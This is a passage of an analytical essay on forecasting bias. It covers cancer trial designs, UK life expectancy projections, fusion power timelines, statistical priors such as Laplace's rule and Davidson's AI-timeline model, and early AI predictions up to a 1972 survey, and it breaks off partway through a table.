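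In 2011, Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues found the same bias in 359 trials run by research groups funded by the US National Cancer Institute. The benefit matched the designers' expectations in only 17% of cases. The overestimates were largest in the trials that ended without a clear answer. *Survival of patients with non-small cell lung cancer without treatment* reports that Djulbegovic's team considered optimism the main reason for inconclusive trials, and that a systematic review by Gan and colleagues also found overly optimistic assumptions about the benefits of cancer treatments. The error has clearly persisted, but these studies can't show whether it has shrunk because they cover different diseases and measure it differently.

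Some of the gap may not be forecast error. A designer may enter the smallest benefit that would make the treatment worth using, without predicting that the treatment will achieve it. This can't explain the whole gap, because the investigators in Kimmelman's survey were also too optimistic when asked directly about their chances of success.

The choice of trials also affects the measured bias. *Magnitude of effect and sample size justification in trials* examined the trials behind cancer drugs that US regulators had approved, and most of those drugs did better than the trials' designers had assumed. Regulators approve drugs that do well, so this sample leaves out most of the disappointments.

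The same designers tend to be too pessimistic about the treatments already in use. *Estimation of expectedness* (Castonguay, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) found that in 12 of 15 ovarian cancer trials, designers had underestimated how well patients on the standard treatment would do. They had overestimated it in none. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcome in randomised trials* found that the comparison group did better than expected in 33 of 45 childhood cancer trials and worse in 11. The median difference between the new and the comparison treatment was zero.

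Castonguay and colleagues suspected that care had improved since the studies that trial designers used for their estimates. If so, the designers kept using old figures while progress continued, much as the IEA did with solar power. Applying a single "optimism correction" to everything in a trial plan would make these estimates worse.

### When researchers judge other people's work

If funding were the only cause of the optimism, specialists with nothing to gain from a trial should be free of it. Kimmelman and colleagues tested this in *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2021) by asking 137 oncologists to each forecast five trials in their own specialty. The oncologists gave the trials an average 34% chance of success, and 40% succeeded, so as a group they were not too optimistic. They were poor at telling which trials would succeed, however, and would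 have scored better by answering 50% every time.

Laboratory researchers did worse. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Kimmelman's group showed cancer researchers the main results of six published experiments on tumours in mice and asked how likely another laboratory was to get the same results. On average, they put the chance of a statistically significant effect in the same direction at 75%. Five of the repeat experiments had results by then, and none had found such an effect. Five is a very small sample. The researchers had no obvious financial reason to overrate other people's experiments.

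Trial designers may simply have trusted the published results too much. Suppose twenty laboratories test equally good drugs and only the three with the most impressive results publish. Luck will have inflated those three results, and a repeat will usually find a smaller effect. Basing a trial's assumptions on a promising early study could therefore make even a designer with no stake in the drug too optimistic, and the problem arises again with each new drug.

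### Life expectancy before 2011

Life expectancy forecasts only partly reflect expectations of medical progress, because smoking, diet and income also affect how long people live. The usual measure, period life expectancy, is the average age people would reach if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives.

For most of the twentieth century, experts underestimated how much life expectancy would rise. Oeppen and Vaupel (*Broken limits to life expectancy*, 2002) found that life expectancy in the world's longest-lived country had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, repeatedly passing the limits experts had proposed. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at just under 65 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already exceeded it.

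Record life expectancy has risen more slowly since 2000, although the failure of so many predicted limits had made it seem reasonable to expect the earlier pace to continue. Sanderson and Scherbov, in *Putting Oeppen and Vaupel to Work*, accepted that nothing guaranteed this, but saw no compelling argument against it. Japanese women held the record in 2000, at just under 85 years. Another quarter of a year per year would have taken it to almost 91 by 2024, but the longest-lived populations had reached only about 88 by then.

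British statisticians also made the earlier, pessimistic error. In *Mortality Projections in the United Kingdom*, Gallop (2008) explains that official projections in many countries assumed death rates would fall more slowly, because much of the earlier progress came from controlling infectious diseases and preventing child deaths, and could not be repeated. But deaths from heart disease and strokes then fell quickly, and older people, especially men, lived longer than the statisticians expected.

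The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which now produces the UK's life expectancy projections, has compared every edition from the 1971-based one onwards with actual outcomes. It found that projections for 20 years ahead were too low by an average of 2.5 years for men and 1.5 years for women. However, the editions published after 2010 have been too high.

In 2014, Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, noted in *the evolution of population projections since 1955* that the projections had "consistently under-estimated the trend rise in longevity". That was true of the past, but the errors were changing direction, and a reader who raised the latest projection for that reason would have made it worse.

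### What happened to the raised projections

Around 2011, life expectancy began to rise more slowly in Britain, the United States and several other rich countries. *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), from the UK Government Actuary's Department (GAD), attributes the British slowdown partly to slower progress against heart disease and strokes, where doctors had already made many of the easier gains. Dementia had also become a more prominent cause of death, and pressure on health and social care after the financial crisis probably contributed. Life expectancy projections were already too optimistic before the COVID-19 pandemic.

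The table lists successive British projections for men. Each edition is named for the year of its starting population data. Each assumes that death rates will eventually fall by a fixed percentage a year, called the long-term rate.

| Edition | Long-term rate | Year projected | Men's life expectancy (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1.0% | 2031 | 82.7 |
| 2010 | 1.2% | 2037 | 83.7 |
| 2012 | 1.2% | 2037 | 84.1 |
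| 2016 | 1.2% | 2041 | 83.4 |
| 2018 | 1.2% | 2043 | 82.6 |
| 2022 | 1.1% | 2047 | 82.1 |
| 2024 | 1.1% | 2049 | 82.4 |

The projections peaked in the 2012 edition (ONS, 2014), which raised projected life expectancy for men in 2023 from 81.4 years to 81.8. ONS's advisers expected life expectancy to rise about as much over the next 25 years as it had over the previous 25. But men's life expectancy was only 79.4 years even in 2024, so the upward revision had made the projection less accurate. For women, the 2012 edition projected 85.2 years in 2023, and the actual figure for 2024 was 83.3.

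Overcorrection for past pessimism does not fully explain why the statisticians' later forecasts were too high. They had raised the long-term rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, but each edition phases that rate in over 25 years. The extra 0.2 points, if phased in evenly, would have lowered projected death rates by only about 0.5% by 2023 and added about a twentieth of a year to life expectancy. The 2006 edition, which still used the 1.0% rate, was also too high. Gallop reports that it projected a life expectancy of 83.9 years for British women in 2017, a level they had still not reached in 2024.

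Most of the error came from the starting rate. The 2006 edition began with death rates falling by about 3.6% a year for men, more than three times the twentieth-century average, and assumed that this pace would slow gradually. Earlier editions had been too low because progress later sped up. By 2006 the data included this faster progress, so the projections carried it forward just as it was about to end.

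The statisticians then lowered their projections step by step. For women, ONS projected 86.2 years for 2041 in the 2016 edition, and ONS lowered this to 85.5 for 2043 in the next one, even though the date was two years later. The combined effect was large for people born in 2020. According to the Health Foundation's *Interpreting the latest life expectancy data*, the 2010 edition expected them to live to 93 on average, and the 2020 edition to 89, which was lower than in the 2002 edition. (These figures are higher than those in the table because they allow for further falls in death rates during people's lives.)

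In the newest edition, published in April 2026, ONS stopped lowering its life expectancy projections. It projects 82.4 years for men and 85.95 for women in 2049, about a tenth of a year more than in the previous edition. ONS kept its long-term rate of improvement at 1.1%, but on its experts' advice it raised the rate in its high scenario from 1.5% to 1.9%, because progress might be much faster. Insurers' actuaries have also become more hopeful. Pacific Life Re's *Older people now expected to live longer than previously predicted* reports that death rates at pensioner ages fell to record lows in 2025 and that the actuaries raised their projections again. It also reports that death rates for men aged 45 to 64 were still above their pre-pandemic average.

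It is too early to tell whether the 2024 edition's projections will prove too high or too low. The record covers many editions but contains only one long run of projections that were too low and one shorter run that were too high.

### Promised breakthroughs

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. American researchers began testing a candidate in people in 1987, so her forecast was about a year too optimistic. This well-known forecast is often misquoted as a promise of a vaccine within two years. Such a promise would have been wrong by decades, since no regulator had approved a vaccine against the virus by the end of 2025.

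Gene therapy, which treats disease by changing or adding genes, also took longer than many of its supporters hoped. American doctors began the first approved trial in 1990, and by 1995 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health had warned researchers against overselling their results. European regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2012, and American regulators approved one in 2017. Many of the early promises had no date, so we can't measure how late they were.

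Someone who had learned from these cases would have expected a long wait for a COVID-19 vaccine. *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches* cites a *New York Times* estimate, based on the usual length of each development stage, that a vaccine might not arrive until 2036. In August 2020, *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* called a wait of 12 to 18 months "highly optimistic" and noted that the influenza vaccine had taken 28 years.

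The specialists were closer. In May 2020, most of the more than 1,000 virus researchers surveyed for *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months. According to *Pandemic preparedness and response*, developers had vaccines approved within 326 days of the sequencing of the virus's genome.

The specialists had reasons to disregard the usual timetable. Research on related coronaviruses had already identified a good target for a vaccine, governments paid for factories before the trials finished, and infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly. The AIDS virus, by contrast, mutates rapidly and hides inside the patient's cells.

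These promises, and the later one that AI would replace radiologists, can't show how often such forecasts come true, because nobody has a full list of them. The same is true of the famous forecasts about flight.

### Why the patterns differ

A trial's designers often need optimistic forecasts to get the trial funded. A team that admits it needs twice as many patients, or twice as long to find them, will ask for more money and may lose to a team that doesn't. Competition for funding also favors unintentional optimism, because the winners will often be teams that honestly underestimated the difficulty. The results arrive years later, when the team may already have funding for another trial. The next treatment is also different enough that the team can easily explain away a past disappointment.

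Learning the outcome quickly helps forecasters, but it doesn't guarantee unbiased forecasts. Oncologists often learn within months whether they were right about how long a patient would live. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, half of 102 patients with incurable cancer lived at least as long as their oncologist had predicted, so the predictions had little bias, though individual ones were often far off. But in Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont's 2000 study of 468 hospice patients, doctors overestimated survival in 63% of cases and underestimated it in 17%. The difference may be partly due to what the doctors were asked. The oncologists had to say how long half of a group of similar patients would live, which encourages doctors to think of past cases rather than their hopes for the patient.

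ONS statisticians' jobs don't depend on optimistic projections, and they get new death figures every year. But they have trouble telling a lasting change from a few bad winters. According to GAD's *2022-based population projections* (2025), ONS lowered its long-term rate of mortality improvement to 1.1% only after actual improvements had fallen short of the previous rate for more than ten years.

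## Why does the record of a technology that has not arrived look too optimistic?

Until a technology arrives, forecasts of its arrival date can be shown to be too early but not too late. A forecast of 2020 has failed if 2020 ends without the technology, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2080 was too pessimistic until the technology exists. Life expectancy forecasts are easier to score because statisticians can check every year whether they were too high or too low.

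### Three forecasters and one invention

Suppose work on an invention begins in year 0, and three people forecast its arrival. Ana says year 30, Ben says year 60 and Chloe says year 90. The invention arrives in year 60.

| Looking back from | Ana (year 30) | Ben (year 60) | Chloe (year 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 40 | Too optimistic, by at least 10 years | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| Year 61 | Too optimistic by 30 years | Correct | Too pessimistic by 30 years |

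In year 40, a journalist who collects every expired forecast finds only Ana's and concludes that people are always too optimistic about this invention. More forecasts wouldn't help. With 300 forecasters divided in the same way, the journalist would find 100 failed forecasts, all too optimistic. Yet the panel's average forecast of year 60 was exactly right, so moving every forecast later would have made the average worse. Chloe's error, which cancels Ana's, becomes visible only once the invention arrives.

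Failed forecasts also tend to be those that looked the shortest distance ahead. AI Impacts, a research group, gives an example in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. People in 1980, 1990 and 2000 divide their forecasts equally between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. Half of the forecasts that expire by the end of 2010 are ten-year ones, although these make up only a third of the total. AI Impacts was criticising Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, which found that failed AI forecasts resembled the whole collection and inferred that recent ones probably had the same faults. Since failed forecasts should look less far ahead than the rest, a close match suggests that the recent forecasts differ from the old ones. The distortion disappears once all the forecasts have expired.

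### Fusion, always thirty years away

Fusion power would use the energy released when light atomic nuclei join, as they do in the Sun. An old joke puts its arrival three decades in the future, whatever the current year. *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* (Popik) traces the wording in its title to a 1990 issue of BusinessWeek, in which the physicist Robert Park added that fusion now seemed to be 60 years away. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) quotes an earlier version from a 1986 panel discussion, in which commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away".

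The first well-known forecasts put fusion closer to twenty years away. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, told a conference in Geneva that someone would find a way to control fusion "within the next two decades", according to the think tank Gateway House. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that when a journalist asked him again at the next conference, he replied "twenty minus two". In early 1958 the British physicist John Cockcroft expected at least ten years and perhaps 50, with "twenty plus" as the most reasonable guess, according to Time's *Toward H-Power*. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) cites a 1960 report that expected about 250 fusion plants in Europe within 20 years. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints a 1968 article headed "Power within 30 years".

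All of these dates have passed, and no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. But ITER's *The "doughnut method" and the Perhapstron* quotes a more cautious view from 1958, that final control of fusion "might still be a lifetime away". If a lifetime is 75 years, that forecast doesn't expire until 2033, so it can't yet be listed as a failure, whether or not it was a good forecast.

### Forecasts that depended on money

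Several official dates came with a condition that people often leave out when they quote them. For example, the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gave a different date for a demonstration reactor at each of five levels of funding.

| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never |
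| Moderately expanding | Early 21st century |
| Aggressive | Late 1990s |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 |

In 1980 Congress found, in a passage still in the U.S. Code, that progress in fusion was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". It called for the budget to double within seven years, but the budget fell. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion in that year's dollars, less than a third of what ERDA's 1976 planners had thought a demonstration reactor would cost. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* puts the yearly budget between 2000 and 2012 at $300 to $400 million. The planners had expected that funding at that level would never produce a working reactor.

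The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990) made the same kind of forecast. It set goals of a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial plant by 2040, but warned that without an early increase in funds the programme would "remain only a research effort". The increase did not come, and by 1996 the government had dropped the 2025 goal as unrealistic.

Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, blames the delays mainly on funding, which he calls "sub-critical" for much of the period. He directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, so he has an interest in this explanation, but the budgets partly support it. A forecast that depends on funding can't be judged right or wrong if the funding never arrives, because nobody knows whether it would have been enough. Predicting when fusion would actually arrive meant forecasting the budget as well, and people who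 quoted the late 1990s without mentioning funding had assumed a generous budget.

### The current dates

Companies now give the earliest dates, mostly in the next decade. IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026) reports that Bob Mumgaard, the head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, expects to supply the American grid in the early 2030s. He urged governments to avoid "the fallacy that the past is prologue", and said that more than 50 fusion companies had raised over $14 billion from private investors. Helion Energy plans to supply Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Gibney's *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (2026) reports that TAE Technologies promises a commercial plant by the early 2030s, but that some researchers say big engineering problems remain.

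The public programme is slower. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026) note in *Science of Nuclear Fusion* that the schedule for ITER, the international experimental reactor under construction in France, now extends to 2039. They doubt that large magnetic machines like ITER will ever supply civilian power, but they would be surprised if no other kind of fusion reactor were running by 2039.

Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, expects all the private fusion companies to fail and cites a list of their old promises as support. Helion had predicted that by 2017 it would reach scientific breakeven, the point at which the fuel releases as much energy as went into heating it. TAE, then called Tri Alpha, had promised a commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and in 2014 Lockheed promised a prototype within five years. Manheimer chose promises whose dates had passed without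 fusion, which ruled out any for the 2030s, so every item on his list had to be too optimistic.

### What the selection effect leaves unexplained

Even so, Helion and TAE missed their own dates and then set later ones. Selection can make a group's forecasting record look worse than it is, but those individual forecasts still failed. Cockcroft's range makes the early forecasters harder to defend, because even its upper limit of 50 years passed in 2008.

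Selection also cannot explain why a whole group's forecast keeps moving later. Takeda and colleagues collected 45 statements about fusion's arrival, published between 1986 and 2022, and fitted a curve to those about the first plant to supply electricity. The last column below is the year of the forecast plus the predicted wait.

| Year | Years away, from the curve | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
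| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The curve uses every statement, whether or not its date has passed, so it isn't biased towards failed forecasts. The implied date slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by ten in the second, then stayed where it was in the third. These numbers are rough, because the curve accounts for only a third of the variation between the statements, and because Takeda and colleagues counted jokes as forecasts. They entered "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy" as a forecast of 50 years.

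A predicted date can slip even if the forecaster is unbiased. Suppose an invention has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year, and a forecaster knows this. At the start, she gives it an even chance of arriving within 30 years. If it hasn't arrived ten years later, she still gives it an even chance of arriving within the next 30 years, so her date has slipped by ten years although she has made no mistake. She would keep estimating 30 more years until the invention arrived.

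Between 1992 and 2002, however, the predicted date for fusion slipped by almost two years for every year that passed. If researchers' estimate of the odds of success in any given year had stayed constant, the date would have slipped by only about half as much. They must have become less hopeful about the odds, which fits the American budget cuts of the period.

### Scoring forecasts before the technology arrives

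Reviewers can score all three imaginary forecasters in year 40 if each gave a probability that the invention would arrive by then. Suppose Ana said 90%, Ben 20% and Chloe 5%. The invention hasn't arrived, so their squared errors are 0.81, 0.04 and 0.0025. This method includes Ben and Chloe, but it always favours whoever gave the lowest chance while the invention is missing. Reviewers can solve that problem by following many inventions, chosen before anyone knows which will arrive. If a forecaster's chances for a hundred inventions add up to 38, about 38 should have arrived.

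Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, shows how much the unexpired forecasts can matter. He looked at 41 questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, that asked when some development in AI would happen. Seven had happened, six of them earlier than forecast, which makes the forecasters look too pessimistic. But the forecasters had given 11 of the questions at least a 25% chance of having happened by that time, and their stated ranges imply that nearly six of those 11 should have, while only four had. If anything, the forecasters were too optimistic, though with so few questions the difference could easily be chance.

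The selection effect can also make forecasts look too low, when reviewers count events that have already happened but leave out those that still might. In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated a forecaster who knew the exact odds of 100,000 events. She still seemed to expect too few of them whenever he checked her record before all the deadlines had passed. Among 2,018 real Metaculus questions, only 35 events had happened before a deadline still in the future, and including them raised the share of events that occurred by about 1.5 percentage points, relative to the forecasts. Lehmann recommends dropping every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened. Better still, forecasters can state a probability for each year, so that reviewers can score the years that are over.

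Technologies that have already arrived offer another fair test, because every date forecast for them can be scored. The Tauri Group's reviewers found about as many of these dates too late as too early. But this test leaves out technologies that never arrived. To avoid both problems, a reviewer has to take all the forecasts made in some past year and follow each one, whatever became of the technology.

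### What seventy years without success can show

People who cite fusion's history often combine two different arguments. The first is that past forecasters named dates that were too early, so today's forecasters probably do too. This works only if forecasters' errors persist. The second is that decades of work have not produced a reactor, so the chance of success in any one year is probably low. This argument does not depend on past forecasts.

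Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, worked out a rule in the 18th century that puts a number on the second argument. Assume that success has the same chance p every year, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of k failures in a row, averaged over those values, is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1).

Given n failed years, the chance that the next m also fail is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and the chance of success within them is

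m / (n + m + 1).

| Failed years so far | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% | 1 |
| 10 | 8% | 48% | 11 |
| 30 | 3% | 24% | 31 |
| 70 | 1.4% | 12% | 71 |

The last column closely matches what Turchi (2022) recalls in *Fusion power's future* from 60 years in the field. When research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was said to be ten years away, and after 20 years it was said to be 20 years away. Turchi meant this as a complaint about promises, but Laplace's rule would have given almost the same forecasts.

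Using both arguments at full strength counts the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst takes into account the 70 years without a fusion reactor and gives fusion a 12% chance of arriving in the next ten. A critic then halves this estimate because earlier forecasts failed. Those forecasts failed because no reactor arrived in those 70 years, which the analyst has already counted. The critic needs another reason to lower the estimate, such as evidence that the analyst uses the same faulty method as the earlier forecasters.

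### Davidson's version for AI

Laplace's rule gives any project an even chance of success in its first year, which is an obvious weakness. Davidson (2021) adapted the rule to avoid this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked when computer programs would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and counted failures from 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI at a meeting at Dartmouth College.

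Davidson set the first-year chance by comparison with other ambitious research goals and with rare, transformative technologies. In the simplest version, the 1 in Laplace's formula becomes a larger number b, where the chance in the first year is 1/(1 + b). With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, b is 299. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the following 16 is then

16 / (64 + 16 + 299) ≈ 4%,

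compared with 20% under Laplace's original rule. The failures hardly matter here, because someone who starts with such low odds expects decades of failure anyway. Davidson also varied how quickly failures should lower the estimate, using a setting he called "virtual successes".

The main objection to counting years is that some years involved much more research effort than others. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, and they have vastly more computing power. Suppose research effort doubles every decade, and each unit of effort counts as one attempt. If the first decade contained one unit, the first seven contained 127 and the eighth will contain 128. Laplace's rule then gives a 50% chance of success in the eighth decade, compared with 12% when each year counts as one attempt. The same reasoning applies to fusion, where badly funded years should count as fewer failures than well-funded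 ones.

Davidson therefore also counted attempts in researcher-years and in computing power, which raised the estimated chance of an early arrival. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of arrival by 2036, and other reasonable choices gave between 1% and 18%. For 2100, his *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives about 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's model by the research group Epoch AI, objected to the idea of an attempt, arguing that a "first trial" has no clear meaning and gives no information about later ones. The objection has some merit, since researchers build on earlier work rather than starting afresh each year. The model also leaves out, by design, how close existing AI systems are to the goal, so a forecaster who can measure that has good reason to depart from its estimates.

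## How optimistic were early AI forecasts?

Davidson counted the years since 1956 in which AI had not reached human level, but left out what people had predicted during those years. A few founders of the field made wildly optimistic predictions between 1957 and 1970, which gave early forecasts their reputation for optimism. But in 1972, when a large group of computer scientists first gave dates, only about a quarter expected human-level AI within 20 years. Researchers published very few dates over the next two decades.

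### What the founders predicted

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting wanted ten people to study AI for two months. In their proposal, quoted in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, they said they expected a "significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. That was optimistic for one summer, but it wasn't a forecast of human-level AI.

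Two of the participants, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, gave dates for their forecasts in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the published version of a speech that Simon gave to operations researchers in November 1957. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. They also expected computers to write music that critics valued, and most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

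The chess forecast was almost 30 years too optimistic, since IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. The theorem forecast was about 29 years too optimistic if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra that a program solved in 1996, and further off by a stricter standard of importance. The music forecast is too vague to score. In the same speech, reprinted in part in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon said a "competent judge" had already found a computer's compositions aesthetically interesting.

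Simon also said that computers would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future", but gave no date. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech, so its optimism was not the general view even then.

Muehlhauser (2016) traced the best-known early forecasts to their original texts and read them in context. The most important ones besides Simon's came from the British mathematician I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

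| Made in | Forecaster | Expected event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion | By 1967 |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989, if within a century |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work people can | By 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
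| 1962 | Good | A machine that sets off explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | A machine far beyond any human intellect, more likely than not | By 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | A machine far beyond any human intellect | About 1994, give or take ten years |

None of these events happened by the expected date, but some of the forecasts are weaker evidence of over-optimism than others. Minsky said in 1961 only that machines "may" surpass people, which can't be shown to be wrong. Good's 1959 dates applied only if someone built the machine by 2059, which he thought more likely than not. He gave his 1965 forecast only a better than even chance, so its failure is weak evidence that he was too optimistic.

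Good's plainer dates are harder to defend. In 1962 he expected the decisive machine in 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, so his forecast had slipped 16 years in eight years. The expected date of fusion power slipped at about the same rate in the 1990s. Minsky's 1967 forecast was also clearly wrong. He was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines, which most people would take to mean by the mid-1990s.

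Simon, Newell, Good and Minsky were therefore too optimistic by decades. John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth meeting, probably was too, but the evidence is second-hand. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford University's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 2006 McCarthy recalled that Dartmouth had disappointed him because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought.

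Part of the optimism came from the belief that chess contained the core of human thought, so a machine that mastered chess would be close to mastering everything else. In 1983, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck attributed this belief to the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s. Deep Blue later mastered chess but could do nothing else. Researchers also underestimated how much computing power they would need. In 1961 Minsky thought an IBM 704 with more memory might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone could do arithmetic about 2.9 million times as fast as that computer. A later forecaster who held neither belief would have no reason to repeat these errors.

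### Two quotations that prove less than they seem to

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often quote this as a failed forecast of human-level AI, but Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI, because Simon went on to list work in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage. The list included operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face.

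In context, Simon's forecast was less optimistic than the quotation suggests, though his claim about what machines could do, read literally, was still wrong in 1980. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. If a machine can file a hundred times as fast as a clerk but dig only twice as fast as a labourer, its owner will use it for filing, and the labourer will keep digging. Simon may therefore have expected people to keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. His forecast of how people would actually be working was much more cautious than his claim about machines. He expected people to be somewhat less involved in the daily work of an organisation and somewhat more involved in maintaining its systems.

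The other quotation, from a November 1970 article in Life magazine, has Minsky predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Decades later he still maintained that the journalist, Brad Darrach, had made it up.

Darrach's other mistakes support Minsky's account. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the Stanford robot the article was about. He also wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get along a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also reported that many other researchers said they needed 15 years, but there is little reason to trust that either.

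Minsky's later account of his own views isn't reliable evidence either. He said that in 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky saying this is from 1981. By 1972 McCarthy was saying that it might take five years or five hundred, but that doesn't show what Minsky thought in 1970. Without the Life quotation, the case that Minsky was too optimistic depends on his 1967 forecast, in which he gave machines a generation rather than three to eight years.

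### The sceptics of the 1960s

Several prominent scientists were more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that expected it to be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. He thought people and computers would work as partners until then, but added that this period might last 10 years or 500. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another Dartmouth participant, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. But he also thought technology forecasts were usually too conservative, because people assumed linear progress when it was exponential.

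At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, remained unconvinced. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

Muehlhauser found that most early AI papers gave no forecast of human-level AI. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the published dates are probably earlier than researchers in general expected. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* supports this with a rough comparison in which surveys gave dates 0 to 23 years later than public statements by similar kinds of people.

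The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most thorough critic. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that AI programs had succeeded quickly on simple, well-defined problems and then stalled. He thought that people rely on context and a sense of what matters, and that researchers could not reduce these to explicit rules. He expanded the argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*.

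Some historians describe Dreyfus as badly misinformed about the state of AI, while others think he was right on many points but tactless and prone to overstatement. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism as one of its five case studies. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, Muehlhauser concluded that he had been largely correct about the methods of the time, and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser also found that AI researchers hardly responded to the argument, and often misrepresented it when they did.

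Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. The narrower claim was a good forecast of the following decade, but the literal one was much too pessimistic about computers in general. Other critics had weaker arguments. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube claimed that a theorem about the limits of formal logic ruled out machine intelligence, but never explained why it didn't also rule out human intelligence.

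Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to the founders, he might have shared their optimism. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would have come closer to Shannon's and Pierce's views. He admits that he can't be sure, because he read all of them knowing how the next 50 years had turned out.

### The 1972 survey

The best evidence of what a wider group expected comes from a poll reported by Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field took part in 1972, and were asked how long it would be before a computing system showed intelligence "at adult human level". Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

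The dates forecast in the first two answers have passed. To measure how wrong those forecasts were, we have to decide when human-level AI arrived, and people who use different standards will disagree about whether it has. The table compares two possibilities.

| Answer in 1972 | Dates it covers | If human-level AI arrived in 2026 | If it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less (27%) | Up to 1992 | Too optimistic by at least 34 years | Too optimistic by at least 34 years |
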